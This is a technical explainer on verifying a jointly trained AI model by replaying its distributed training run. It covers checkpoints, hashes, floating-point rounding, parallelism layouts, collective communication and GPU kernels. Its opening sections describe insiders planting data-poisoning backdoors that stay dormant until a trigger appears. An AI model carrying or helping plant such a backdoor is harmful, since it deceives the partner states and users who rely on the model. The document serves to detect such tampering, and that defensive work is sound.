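# Replaying a distributed training run on a different cluster or another vendor's chips

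## Why a partner state would replay a training run

To train a large AI model, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Replaying a training run means repeating the recorded computation from a saved state, with the same data and settings, and comparing the results. An engineer might do this to find a bug. A state that has trained a model jointly with other states might do it on its own machines to check that nobody altered the run.

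### A joint project and its insiders

Plans for projects of this kind date back to at least 2023, when Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a single institution, backed by its member states, be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Later plans are more modest. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would leave ultimate control with the member countries, which would at first be European states and partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a partnership as a way for its members to preserve their sovereignty. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have already agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab, a public-private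 venture with over €1 billion in initial funding, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

Somebody has to host the chips, and a fairly small group of engineers will be able to change the data, the code or the weights. Suppose most of these engineers answer to one partner state. Another partner state, which contributed money and data, receives the final weights as a very large file of numbers. It can test how the model behaves, but it cannot directly see how the weights were produced.

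A partner state could reasonably worry that someone tampered with a model during training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, count both nation states and insiders among the main threats to a model's integrity, and insiders start with direct access to the training machines and data. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is bad behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. Banerjee and Aarne think that tests of outward behaviour are unlikely to find even a basic one. Auditors can also examine the training process itself, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run "may struggle to rule out foul play".

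Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a detailed plan for a project led by the United States, deals mostly with the risk that a member seizes the model. Leaders of all the founding members would hold kill switches for the data centres. The weights would be encrypted and split among the founders, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. These measures would not tell the other members whether the run that produced the model followed the agreed rules. The draft treaty provides for oversight of large training runs that members carry out on their own account, but not of the project's own runs. Yet it suggests a rule that a hostile insider would want to break, that the AI must not be loyal to any single country. Some other proposals, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys, would let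 a large run start only after all parties had signed it cryptographically. The signatures would show what the parties authorised, but not what the engineers then ran.

A replay goes at that remaining question. The project's record amounts to a claim: this code, with these settings, on this data in this order, turned that starting state into this final one. If an insider slipped in unrecorded documents, patched the code for an afternoon or overwrote some weights between two steps, the recorded inputs should no longer lead to the recorded outputs. (Poisoned data that all the members approved will replay perfectly well.)

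### Steps, checkpoints and hashes

Training proceeds in steps. At each training step the cluster runs a batch of examples through the model, the forward pass, and gets predictions together with a number, the loss, for how wrong they are. The backward pass then works out the gradient: for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, updates the weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, write this structure as

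$$g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i)), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the batch, $f_{W_i}$ the model with its current weights, $L$ the loss and $u$ the optimizer's rule. Each step starts from the weights that the previous one left, so any difference between two runs, guilty or innocent, passes into everything that follows. And $u$ may draw on earlier gradients as well as the latest one, usually through running averages, so the weights alone are not enough to pick up a run in the middle.

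A checkpoint therefore has to contain the optimizer state too. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking a training provider's work, defines the state after step $t$ as the pair $(W_t, Z_t)$, weights and optimizer state. In practice a checkpoint also needs the run's position in the data and the state of any random-number generators. A checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. Its state hash is only a few dozen bytes, and changing a single bit of the checkpoint changes the hash completely. So the original cluster can send hashes to all members during the run and keep the checkpoints in storage. If anyone swaps a checkpoint later, it will no longer match its hash.

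Hashes also make it quick to find where two runs diverge. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes a scheme in which an auditor repeats the training and both sides arrange their checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree. Each entry above the bottom row is a hash of the entries beneath it, so the top hash depends on every checkpoint in the run. If the two top hashes differ, the auditor searches down the tree, halving the range each time, until it finds two neighbouring checkpoints where the earlier one matches and the later one does not. With a million checkpoints, this takes about twenty comparisons.

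### Replaying the run, replaying a piece, training again

The obvious test is to replay the whole run, from the first weights to the last. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, called this unworkable for a state inspecting another state's training, for four reasons. The developer would not want to reveal its data, weights and settings. The replay would require as much computation as the original run. Hardware noise would make even two honest repetitions diverge. And a cheat might construct a second, false record that leads to the same weights. The first reason matters less between partners, since the data and the model belong to all of them, though a split-key scheme like Forethought's would keep any single member from reading the weights. The other three reasons still apply.

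Replaying pieces of the run takes less compute than replaying all of it. The verifier, here the suspicious member state or a body acting for it, restores a checkpoint on its own hardware, runs the recorded batches up to the next checkpoint and compares the result with that checkpoint. In the version described in *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps and, at the end of each pass through the data, commits to that pass's checkpoints with a Merkle tree. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will re-run. The draw uses randomness that did not exist at the time of the commitment, so the trainer cannot predict which segments will be checked. Piecewise replay also limits drift, because every segment starts from the committed state.

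Sampling can easily miss rare tampering. If one segment out of 10,000 has been tampered with and the verifier re-runs 100, the chance of checking that segment is one in a hundred. Spot checks work against someone who has to tamper often, but an insider with 250 documents may not have to. Re-running every segment avoids this problem, and many machines can share the work because, with committed checkpoints, no segment has to wait for another. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) divide the audit of their language model among independent auditors, who each certify single steps and together are meant to cover the run.

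Training a fresh model from the same recipe is different from replaying the original run, although people often call it reproduction. Anyone with enough chips can do it for open-source projects that publish their weights, data and recipe. The result, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, is a similar model with slightly different weights, so retraining cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published recipe. It would cost a partner state about as much as a full replay but show only that the recipe produces a similar model.

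### Why honest machines disagree

Computers hold most of the numbers in training in floating-point form: a sign, a limited number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. Most results of an operation do not fit the format exactly, so the chip rounds them to a nearby number that does. The common 16-bit format has eleven significant binary digits. Its largest finite value is 65504, and near that value the numbers it can represent lie 32 apart. Take the sum of 65504, −65504 and 1:

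$$(65504 + (-65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$65504 + ((-65504) + 1) = 65504 + (-65504) = 0$$

In the second line, the exact inner sum is −65503. The format cannot represent that number, so the sum rounds to −65504 and the 1 is lost. Both answers follow the format's rules. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the result depends on how the terms are grouped.

The example is deliberately extreme. In training, the disagreement usually starts in the last digits, and calculating with more digits and rounding at the end doesn't always remove it. Srivastava and colleagues show this by adding 10.02, roughly 13.1628 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic, in two different orders. The two results differ only in the lowest bits, but the true sum lies almost exactly halfway between two 16-bit numbers, so one result rounds to 23.390625 and the other to 23.375.

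Sums like these make up a model's matrix multiplications, its loss and its gradients. An operation that adds many numbers into one is called a reduction, and the way it groups and orders the numbers is called the reduction order. Chips get their speed from adding in parallel, and the reduction order depends on the kind of chip and on how the engineers have divided the work among thousands of them. A verifier with a smaller cluster, or with another vendor's chips, will by default add the same numbers in a different order.

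Determinism and reproducibility across hardware are different properties, though engineers often use "deterministic" and "reproducible" interchangeably. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits each time on the same hardware, software and layout. It is reproducible across hardware if it gives the same bits on different kinds of machine, such as a graphics processor and an ordinary processor, or two models of graphics processor. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which guarantees only that results repeat on the same setup. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA processor with the same software version and random seed and the deterministic settings switched on, and the runs still diverged. So when the host of a joint project assures its partners that the run was deterministic, that may be true but of little help to a partner with different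 machines.

### What counts as a match

How serious these problems are for the verifier depends on what it accepts as agreement. The strictest standard is a bitwise match, which requires every bit of the replayed state to equal the original and which the verifier can check by comparing two hashes. This standard gives a tamperer no room to change the state undetected, but it also rejects honest runs whose replay differs only in rounding.

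A tolerance is more forgiving. The verifier measures how far apart the two sets of weights are and accepts anything below a limit. In the method Shavit borrowed from earlier work on proving who trained a model, a replay of $k$ steps from checkpoint $W_i$ passes if

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \epsilon,$$

where $W'_{i+k}$ is the verifier's result and the limit $\epsilon$ depends on the number of steps and the noise one expects. *SciCheck* instead judges the gap relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, which seems sensible, since the same absolute error means more where the model has hardly changed. Hashes are no use for measuring the gap: two states that differ in one bit have unrelated hashes, so the verifier needs the weights themselves. It also has to defend its choice of limit, and whatever lies under the limit goes unexamined.

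The loosest standard is similar behaviour, meaning that both models score about the same on the same tests. Retraining from a recipe can meet no stricter standard. Similar behaviour is nearly useless as a check for tampering, because anyone who plants a backdoor makes sure the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Even without tampering, models trained on different processors can have similar overall accuracy and still give very different predictions, as Srivastava and colleagues note.

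### Re-execution in proposals for verifying agreements

The idea of checking another state's training by re-running parts of it comes from work on treaties between rivals, which typically limit what anyone may train. In Shavit's paper, an early statement of the idea, chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a training transcript, consisting of the settings, the data sequence and intermediate checkpoints, and would have to show that it leads to the logged weights. Verifiers, whether governments or international bodies, would then re-run sampled segments on a cluster that both sides trust. Shavit asked only for approximate agreement, which may be enough for an inspector who wants to know how much computation a run used, or broadly what kind of data. A partner state looking for a few hundred planted documents needs a more exact match.

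Re-execution has since become a regular, though not universal, part of the verification literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include rerunning declared workloads. These are Baker and colleagues' report, a report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, and the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report recommends that data centres log their chips' activity and that verifiers re-run a fraction of it on mutually trusted hardware. Newer work looks at how to obtain trustworthy records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*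 (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world to secure raw evidence for later checks. None of this is ready for use between states; *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates proof-of-training methods as still needing research and development.

This literature gives joint projects surprisingly little scrutiny. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues class agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable today, arguing that shared institutions tend to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing their contributions. That is plausible for money and chip-hours, but much less so for a backdoor, which would not show up in the project's accounts.

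Baker and colleagues come closest to addressing the partner state's technical problem. In their plan, a verifier re-executes training between randomly chosen neighbouring checkpoints. They warn that this may fail even when the trainer is honest, because large-scale training depends on the particular hardware products used and on their random behaviour. They suggest either eliminating every source of variation, possibly at significant cost, or modelling the variation statistically and looking for cheating beyond it. The second approach works only if the variation in honest training is not large enough to hide the differences caused by cheating.

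## How dividing the work among chips changes the result

Some of the honest variation that worried Baker and colleagues comes from differences between chips, but much of it would remain if every chip were identical. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the examples, matrices and layers among thousands of chips, in an arrangement called the run's parallelism layout. Many of these divisions split a sum across chips, and a verifier with a smaller cluster will usually need a different layout.

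### The same four numbers, added three ways

Suppose that a chip keeps only three significant digits, and that the four parts of a batch contribute 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and −1.00 to the gradient of one weight. A single chip works through them from left to right. It adds 0.004 to 1.00, gets 1.004 and rounds back to 1.00, and the second 0.004 disappears in the same way. Two chips that take two neighbouring parts each get something else, and if the first chip takes the first and last parts instead, the answer changes again:

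$$((1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004) + (-1.00) = 0$$

$$(1.00 + 0.004) + (0.004 + (-1.00)) = 1.00 - 0.996 = 0.004$$

$$(1.00 + (-1.00)) + (0.004 + 0.004) = 0.008$$

Only the last result is exact, but all three were computed honestly, and each arrangement gives its own answer every time. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a real language model. Some of the model's predictions changed when it was split across four graphics processors (GPUs) instead of two, while a repeat on two GPUs matched bit for bit.

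The result depends on how the additions are grouped, so a verifier can use one chip to reproduce the result of two by computing their partial sums one after the other and then adding them. To do this, the verifier has to know where the cluster split each sum in a training step and in what order it added the partial sums.

### Which sums get cut

The oldest and simplest method is data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, a replica, and each replica computes the gradient for its own share of the batch. The replicas then add their gradients and all make the same update. Often even one replica's share is too big for its memory, so the replica works through it in smaller micro-batches and keeps a running total. With $R$ replicas, $M$ micro-batches each and $B$ examples in all, the gradient is

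$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_{r,m},$$

where $g_{r,m}$ is the summed gradient of one micro-batch. A cluster with 64 replicas and 4 micro-batches each processes 256 micro-batches per step. A verifier with 8 replicas can process the same 256, at 32 each, but by default it will group them differently. Changing the size of the micro-batches regroups the sum at a lower level too, because the chip adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a micro-batch inside one matrix multiplication.

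Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every replica stores all the weights and the whole optimizer state. Fully sharded data parallelism gives each chip a slice of both. The chips copy a layer's weights from one another shortly before they need them, which doesn't change the values. Splitting the update among chips doesn't change the result either, because the usual optimizers update each weight separately. The gradient sum can still differ, as in plain data parallelism, though each chip now receives the total only for its own slice. When Donaghy and colleagues computed such a sum on a single device, it agreed with the cluster's result to about one part in $10^{11}$, but the bits differed.

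Tensor parallelism cuts individual matrix multiplications. Each entry of a product $Y = XW$ is a sum over a shared dimension $k$:

$$Y_{mn} = \sum_{k} X_{mk} W_{kn}.$$

If each chip takes some of the columns of $W$, it computes the whole sum for each of its entries of $Y$. If each chip takes some of the rows, it sums over only part of $k$, and the chips must add their partial matrices together. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, describe how the two splits usually alternate. In both the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer layer, engineers split the first multiplication by columns and the last by rows, so the chips need to add their results only once, at the end of each part. Doing that addition in a repeatable way does not guarantee the same result if the number of chips changes,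 because each chip first sums its own part of $k$, and those parts are shorter when there are more chips.

Zhang and colleagues analyse the forward pass, where the column cut leaves every sum whole. In the backward pass, the column cut splits a sum and the other cut does not, because the gradient with respect to a layer's input, $dX = dY\,W^{\top}$, sums over the columns of $W$. *KOSMOS* (Magro, Martin and colleagues, 2026), an AMD library for overlapping communication with computation, therefore includes an extra summing step for the input gradient. Even a cut that leaves every sum whole can change bits indirectly, because it makes the matrices narrower and the chip's software may then pick a different kernel, which divides the sum differently within the chip.

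Context parallelism divides long texts. In the attention part of a layer, the model compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, which gives scores $s_j$, and then averages those tokens' values $v_j$ with weights that grow exponentially with the score:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j - m}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j - m}}.$$

Subtracting the largest score, $m$, keeps the exponentials in range. Both sums run over all the keys, which now sit on different chips. As Rhyner and colleagues explain, efficient software goes through the keys block by block, keeping a running maximum and running totals of the numerator and denominator. Whenever a new block contains a higher score, the software multiplies both totals by $e^{m_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{new}}}$. Moving a block boundary therefore changes where these extra multiplications round, as well as how the terms are grouped. In the backward pass,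 the gradients for queries sum over blocks of keys and the gradients for keys and values sum over blocks of queries, so both divisions affect the result. Some attention kernels also let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. With those kernels, even the original cluster would not produce the same bits twice, and a record of the layout would not help.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative sub-networks, called experts, on different chips. The token's home chip then adds the experts' outputs, weighted by the router. KOSMOS waits until all of a token's outputs have arrived before adding them. If a program added them on arrival, network traffic would determine the order of addition. The gradient of an expert's weights is a longer sum, over every token the expert received from anywhere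 in the group. The order of the tokens in the expert's memory determines the order of addition, so Magro and colleagues sort them by a repeatable method to keep this gradient bitwise stable. A router can also magnify small differences, because a slight change in its probabilities may send a token to entirely different experts, as Zhang and colleagues note.

### Why pipelines are almost harmless

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, some consecutive layers. Each stage passes its results forward to the next and gradients back to the previous one. These numbers arrive unchanged, and pipelining doesn't split the sums within any layer. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) spread the model Mistral Small 3 over one, two and four NVIDIA A100 GPUs this way and got identical bits. The degree of tensor parallelism, however, had to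 stay fixed for the bits to match.

AMD's training guide, *Determinism and reproducibility*, lists pipeline parallelism among the settings that can change a run's numbers. This is consistent with Cankaya's result, because Cankaya ran already trained models, while training includes sums that span more than one layer.

Parts of a pipeline sit idle unless it processes several micro-batches at once, so engineers who change the number of stages often change the number of micro-batches too. This changes how the gradients are grouped when they are summed. A verifier can avoid this regrouping by keeping the original micro-batches and adding their gradients in the original order.

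The global gradient norm is harder to spot. Many training runs limit the size of each update: they compute

$$\lVert g \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

over every weight in the model and, if the norm exceeds a limit $c$, multiply the whole gradient by $c / \lVert g \rVert$. Each stage adds up the squares for its own layers and the stages then combine their totals, so the number of stages affects the grouping. (Tensor parallelism and sharding cut this sum too.) It produces only one number, but whenever the limit applies, every weight's update depends on that number, and a difference in its last bit can reach the entire model within one step.

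Some models also use a single table of embeddings twice, at the first layer to turn tokens into vectors and at the last to turn vectors into predictions. The table's gradient then has a part $a_m$ from the first layer and a part $b_m$ from the last, for each micro-batch $m$. On one chip, the software may add all of them to one running total in the order in which they appear. In a pipeline, the first and last stages typically each hold a copy of the table and keep their own totals, which they combine at the end. With two micro-batches:

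$$\text{one chip: } ((b_1 + a_1) + b_2) + a_2 \qquad \text{pipeline: } (a_1 + a_2) + (b_1 + b_2)$$

A verifier without a pipeline can imitate the second form by keeping two totals, provided it knows that the original cluster did.

### How chips add up their partial sums

Once each chip has its partial sum, the chips combine them in a communication step called a collective operation. In an all-reduce, every chip gets the complete total, and in a reduce-scatter, each chip gets the total for one slice of the data. On NVIDIA hardware, the NCCL library usually does this, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) traced its methods step by step in *Demystifying NCCL*.

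The ring method arranges the chips in a circle and cuts the data into as many segments as there are chips. With four chips and segments A to D, chip 1 first sends its version of A to chip 2, chip 2 sends B to chip 3, chip 3 sends C to chip 4, and chip 4 sends D to chip 1. Each chip adds what it receives to its own version of that segment and passes the sum along. After three rounds of addition, the chips have added their versions of A in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and chip 4 holds the total. The finished segments then travel round the circle once more, without further arithmetic, until every chip has them all.

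Each segment starts at a different chip so that all the links are busy at the same time. If every segment started at chip 1, the other chips would have to wait for their turn. But this means that the order of addition depends on where in the data a number sits. Suppose that chips 1 to 4 hold the contributions from the earlier example, 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and −1.00, at some position in every segment:

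| Segment | Order of chips | Running sum, three digits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.004, 0.008, −0.992, 0.008 | 0.008 |
| C | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.004, −0.996, 0.004, 0.008 | 0.008 |
| D | 4, 1, 2, 3 | −1.00, 0, 0.004, 0.008 | 0.008 |

So a single all-reduce can turn the same four contributions into two different totals.

In the tree method, the chips at the bottom send their numbers to a parent, which adds its own and passes the sum upwards. The chip at the root completes the total and sends it back down. According to Hu and colleagues, NCCL's trees branch only between servers, and the GPUs inside one server form a chain. *Snoopie* (2026), a tool that visualises traffic between GPUs, shows this chain in its traffic data, where GPU 0 and GPU 7, at the two ends, moved less data than the GPUs between them. To use the network fully,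 NCCL builds two different trees and splits the data between them, so the order of addition again depends on a number's position in the data. A verifier whose servers hold four GPUs instead of eight would have shorter chains and more branching, even with the same total number of GPUs.

In recursive doubling, chips 1 and 2 swap their numbers and both compute the sum, as do chips 3 and 4. Each chip then swaps sums with a member of the other pair and adds again, so all four hold (first + second) + (third + fourth), which is 0.004 in the example. Every further round doubles the number of contributions in each sum, so 1,024 chips need ten rounds. Donaghy and colleagues used this pairing between servers when they trained OPEN-1B, and their replay has to reproduce it, including the rule for leftover chips when the number of chips is not a power of two.

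With NVIDIA's SHARP technology, a network switch can add the chips' numbers together as they pass through it. NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, the reference page for NCCL's settings, describes a version for the switches that link GPUs of the Hopper generation and later. NCCL turns it on automatically on suitable hardware. Both the order of addition and the precision of the running sum may then depend on the switch. For a recent set of NCCL routines, NVIDIA gives 32 bits as the usual width of the running sum, but 16 bits for 8-bit data on systems with these switches. Hu and colleagues left switch-based methods out of their analysis because the methods depend so heavily on particular hardware, which is also a problem for a verifier without that hardware. AMD's counterpart to NCCL, RCCL, accepts the setting for the GPU-linking switches but ignores it, according to AMD's *RCCL environment variables*.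 A verifier with AMD chips would have to find out how the switch adds and imitate it in software.

Newer software can also bypass the standard collectives. In the reduce-scatter that Magro and colleagues built for KOSMOS, each chip fetches the pieces for its slice from all the other chips, adds them in a fixed order at 32-bit precision and rounds once at the end. They report that this accumulates less error than RCCL's ring. The method is repeatable, but a cluster that uses RCCL's ring for the same sum may get different bits.

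### Who chooses the method

Engineers usually don't choose the communication method themselves. According to NVIDIA's reference, NCCL by default picks from the available methods automatically, based on the chips and how they are connected. Hu and colleagues report that the choice also depends on message size and built-in performance estimates. In their tests on up to 16 servers, trees were faster for small messages and rings for large ones, so a single training step may well use both.

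NCCL also sets the number of parallel channels that carry the data, based partly on message size and bandwidth, and selects one of three transfer protocols. The protocol meant for large messages has a 4 MiB buffer per channel, while the one meant for sending small messages quickly has 256 KiB. The channels and buffers determine how NCCL cuts the data into segments, so two clusters could both use a ring of eight GPUs and still start the sum for the same weight at different chips.

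Different vendors' libraries share some methods. AMD's RCCL started as a port of NVIDIA's NCCL, and *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2020) found that the two shared their core ring and tree methods. That should make it easier for an AMD cluster to reproduce an NVIDIA cluster's order of addition, at least where no switch was involved. Intel's library has a different set of methods. An example in Intel's *Environment Variables* assigns recursive doubling to messages of up to 8,192 bytes, Rabenseifner's algorithm to messages of up to about a megabyte, and rings to anything larger. Software updates can also change which method is used. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* announces a new cost model for comparing methods and new default routines on Blackwell GPUs, so a verifier with matching hardware but a different software version might add in a different order.

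Forcing one method solves only part of the problem. AMD's training guide describes a deterministic mode that makes every collective use a ring, but warns that full determinism generally also requires the same number of chips, the same layout and the same library versions. This is expected because a ring of 8 and a ring of 16 group their terms differently. Huawei's library for its Ascend chips leaves deterministic reductions off by default. Huawei's *HCCL_DETERMINISTIC* describes a "strict" setting that also keeps the order of addition uniform, but it is slower and requires the same number of cards in every server. Huawei recommends it for running models rather than training them.

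This preference for speed is older than AI clusters. The MPI standard, which governs communication on many supercomputers, strongly recommends, but does not require, that a reduction give the same result whenever its inputs are the same. A 2012 thread on the mpich-discuss mailing list, *determinism in collectives*, quotes this recommendation, including the caveat that following it may rule out optimisations that use the processors' physical location.

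A joint project would therefore have to agree on the method in advance or log it. Existing tools make logging at least partly possible. NVIDIA's reference includes options for logging how NCCL tunes its methods and for saving the network topology it detected. Because NCCL is open source, a verifier could in principle work out from such a log which chip added which numbers together. This would be laborious for thousands of chips, and the original cluster's operators would need to turn on logging before the run starts.

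### Shuffled data, random numbers and buckets

A replay can also go wrong before any rounding happens. Donaghy and colleagues point out that in ordinary training software, the order of the batches depends on the number of data-parallel workers. Each worker has its own random-number generator, queue of examples and share of the dataset, so halving the number of workers changes which examples end up in the same batch. The mismatch is far larger than a rounding difference, and a verifier that looks only at the weights could mistake it for the work of someone who had swapped documents. A simple remedy is for the original cluster to log which examples went into each micro-batch, or to define a single data stream that does not depend on the cluster, as OPEN-1B does.

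Random numbers cause a similar problem. To build *EasyScale*, a system that lets a training job move between different numbers of GPUs, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) had to find everything that changed when the job moved. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, uses a random number generator on the GPU, and the programs that load and alter training examples use several others. Each worker has its own generator states, so a checkpoint must contain the states of all the original workers, and a verifier with fewer chips must still use every one of them. *EasyScale* preserves these states by keeping the number of logical workers fixed, each with its own states and a fixed place in the communication order. When fewer GPUs are available, several workers take turns on one. Donaghy and colleagues note that even on a single NVIDIA GPU, where each random number is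 used depends on how the chip divides the computation among its parallel lanes.

The last cause is the way gradients are grouped for communication, which can change how their sums round. Training software packs the gradients of several layers into a bucket and sends each bucket as soon as it is full, before the whole gradient is ready. In a ring, the order in which a gradient's contributions are added depends on its position in the bucket, so repacking the buckets can change the sums. NVIDIA's 2019 talk *Determinism in Deep Learning* reported that training with Horovod, a distributed training library that filled its buckets with whichever gradients were ready, was deterministic on two GPUs but not on more. Two contributions have only one possible sum, since $a + b$ and $b + a$ round to the same number, but with three or more the result can depend on which are added first.

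PyTorch, the software that Li and colleagues modified, first packs gradients into buckets in an order derived from the model's structure. After the first batch, it repacks them in the order in which the gradients arrived. When a job restarts, perhaps with a different number of chips, PyTorch returns to the default buckets, so the first batch may add its gradients in a different order. This affects verifiers because every replayed segment begins with a restart. The verifier's software starts with the default buckets, while the original cluster may have been thousands of steps into its run and using the repacked ones. The first replayed step can then differ even on identical machines with an identical layout. Li and colleagues avoided this by saving the contents of the buckets in the checkpoint and rebuilding them before training resumes.

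## How chips and vendor software round differently

A verifier could copy the original layout exactly and still get different bits, because each chip also divides its own share of the work. A modern GPU contains a hundred or more smaller processors, and the program that runs an operation on them, called a kernel, determines which processor adds which numbers. The circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers also round differently between vendors, and even between generations of one vendor's chips.

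### Tiles and split sums

A matrix-multiplication kernel usually cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one processor, which computes the whole sum over the shared dimension $k$ for every entry in the tile. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that tile size does not affect the result, because each entry has its own running total whichever processor computes it.

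Small matrices don't produce enough tiles to go round. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of a 1,024 × 1,024 output in tiles of 128 × 128. That makes 64 tiles, but an NVIDIA H100 has 132 processors, so more than half would have nothing to do. A split-K kernel puts them to work by cutting each sum into $S$ stretches, $K_1$ to $K_S$, for different processors:

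$$Y_{mn} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(\sum_{k \in K_s} X_{mk} W_{kn}\Big)$$

The inner sums run in parallel and the chip adds their results at the end, much as the cluster does in tensor parallelism. Yang and colleagues probed cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, and found that on a GB300 it cut one sum of 576 products into three stretches of 192. A split-K kernel may keep the partial results at 32 bits or round them to 16 before adding them, so a verifier needs to know that precision as well as where the cuts fall. Stream-K kernels, which spread the work more evenly, cut the sums for different tiles in different places, so no single list of cuts describes the whole matrix.

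### How software picks a kernel

Engineers normally call a matrix multiplication and let a library choose the kernel. NVIDIA's cuBLAS chooses based on the dimensions of the matrices, using a proprietary cost model. AMD's rocBLAS and hipBLASLt have their own kernels and selection rules, and the XLA compiler plans the operation for Google's TPUs when it compiles the program. The same line of code can therefore easily add numbers in a different order on each vendor's chips.

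The order of additions can also change on a single chip. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. It then multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, and multiplied just the first row by the same matrix. The two results for the first row differed by as much as 1,669, where the individual products being summed were as large as a million. They differed because the library used one method for a single row and another for 2,048 rows. A verifier who changes the micro-batch size to suit a smaller cluster also changes the matrix dimensions, and may get different kernels throughout the model.

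Library updates can do the same. When Cankaya ran trained models under different versions of NVIDIA's software, minor updates changed nothing, but major ones shifted the models' internal values by 1–5%.

Autotuning makes it harder to predict which kernel will run. PyTorch's compiler can generate kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, and an autotuner then times a list of configurations and keeps the fastest. Yang and colleagues put the number of possible configurations for a matrix multiplication in the thousands. Some settings, such as how many loads from memory are in flight at once, don't affect the result, while others change how the sum is grouped, which can change the rounding. If the timings are close, the autotuner could choose different kernels on two identical servers. The original cluster would have to save the autotuner's choices along with its other settings, or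 switch the autotuner off.

### Thread, warp and block

Normalisation layers, the loss and the gradient norm also need long sums, which GPUs compute with their ordinary arithmetic units. Yang and colleagues describe three levels at which a GPU builds such a sum. Suppose 64 threads, the smallest units of execution on the chip, have to add 256 values. Each thread first adds four values in its own registers. NVIDIA's chips run threads in groups of 32, called warps, so there are two warps here. The threads in each warp exchange partial sums in pairs until the warp has one total. The two warps then combine their totals through fast memory shared within their block, a larger group of threads.

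AMD's data-centre chips run threads in groups of 64, so one group would handle all the exchanges and the last level would disappear. The pairing can also differ. By default, Triton's code for NVIDIA first pairs threads 16 apart, while its code for AMD first pairs threads 8 apart. Thread 0 therefore adds a different thread's partial sum first, even if each thread starts with the same four values on both chips.

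Software controls all three levels, so programmers can in principle impose the same order on both vendors' chips, but they can't control what happens inside a matrix unit.

### Arithmetic fixed in silicon

NVIDIA calls its matrix units tensor cores, and AMD uses the name matrix cores. A single instruction multiplies two small tiles and adds the products to a running total in a register called the accumulator. IEEE 754, the standard for ordinary floating-point arithmetic, would require correct rounding after each addition. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), matrix units skip this rounding because the extra circuitry would be relatively expensive and AI tends to tolerate rounding errors.

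The vendors do not document what their units do instead. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed carefully chosen numbers to ten generations of NVIDIA and AMD chips and wrote rules that explained the outputs. They then tested each instruction on more than a million sets of random inputs, and the rules predicted every bit of the outputs except the encoding of some invalid results.

An NVIDIA tensor core starts by multiplying each pair of inputs exactly. It finds the largest exponent, $e_{\max}$, among the products and the running total, and shifts the other terms to line up with it. The circuit has room for only $F$ binary places below that exponent, so every term becomes a multiple of

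$$2^{\,e_{\max} - F}$$

and anything smaller disappears. The unit then adds the shortened terms exactly and truncates the sum to the output format. Within a block of products that the unit adds together, the order makes no difference. But a single large term costs all the others in its block their low bits, so it matters a great deal which products share a block.

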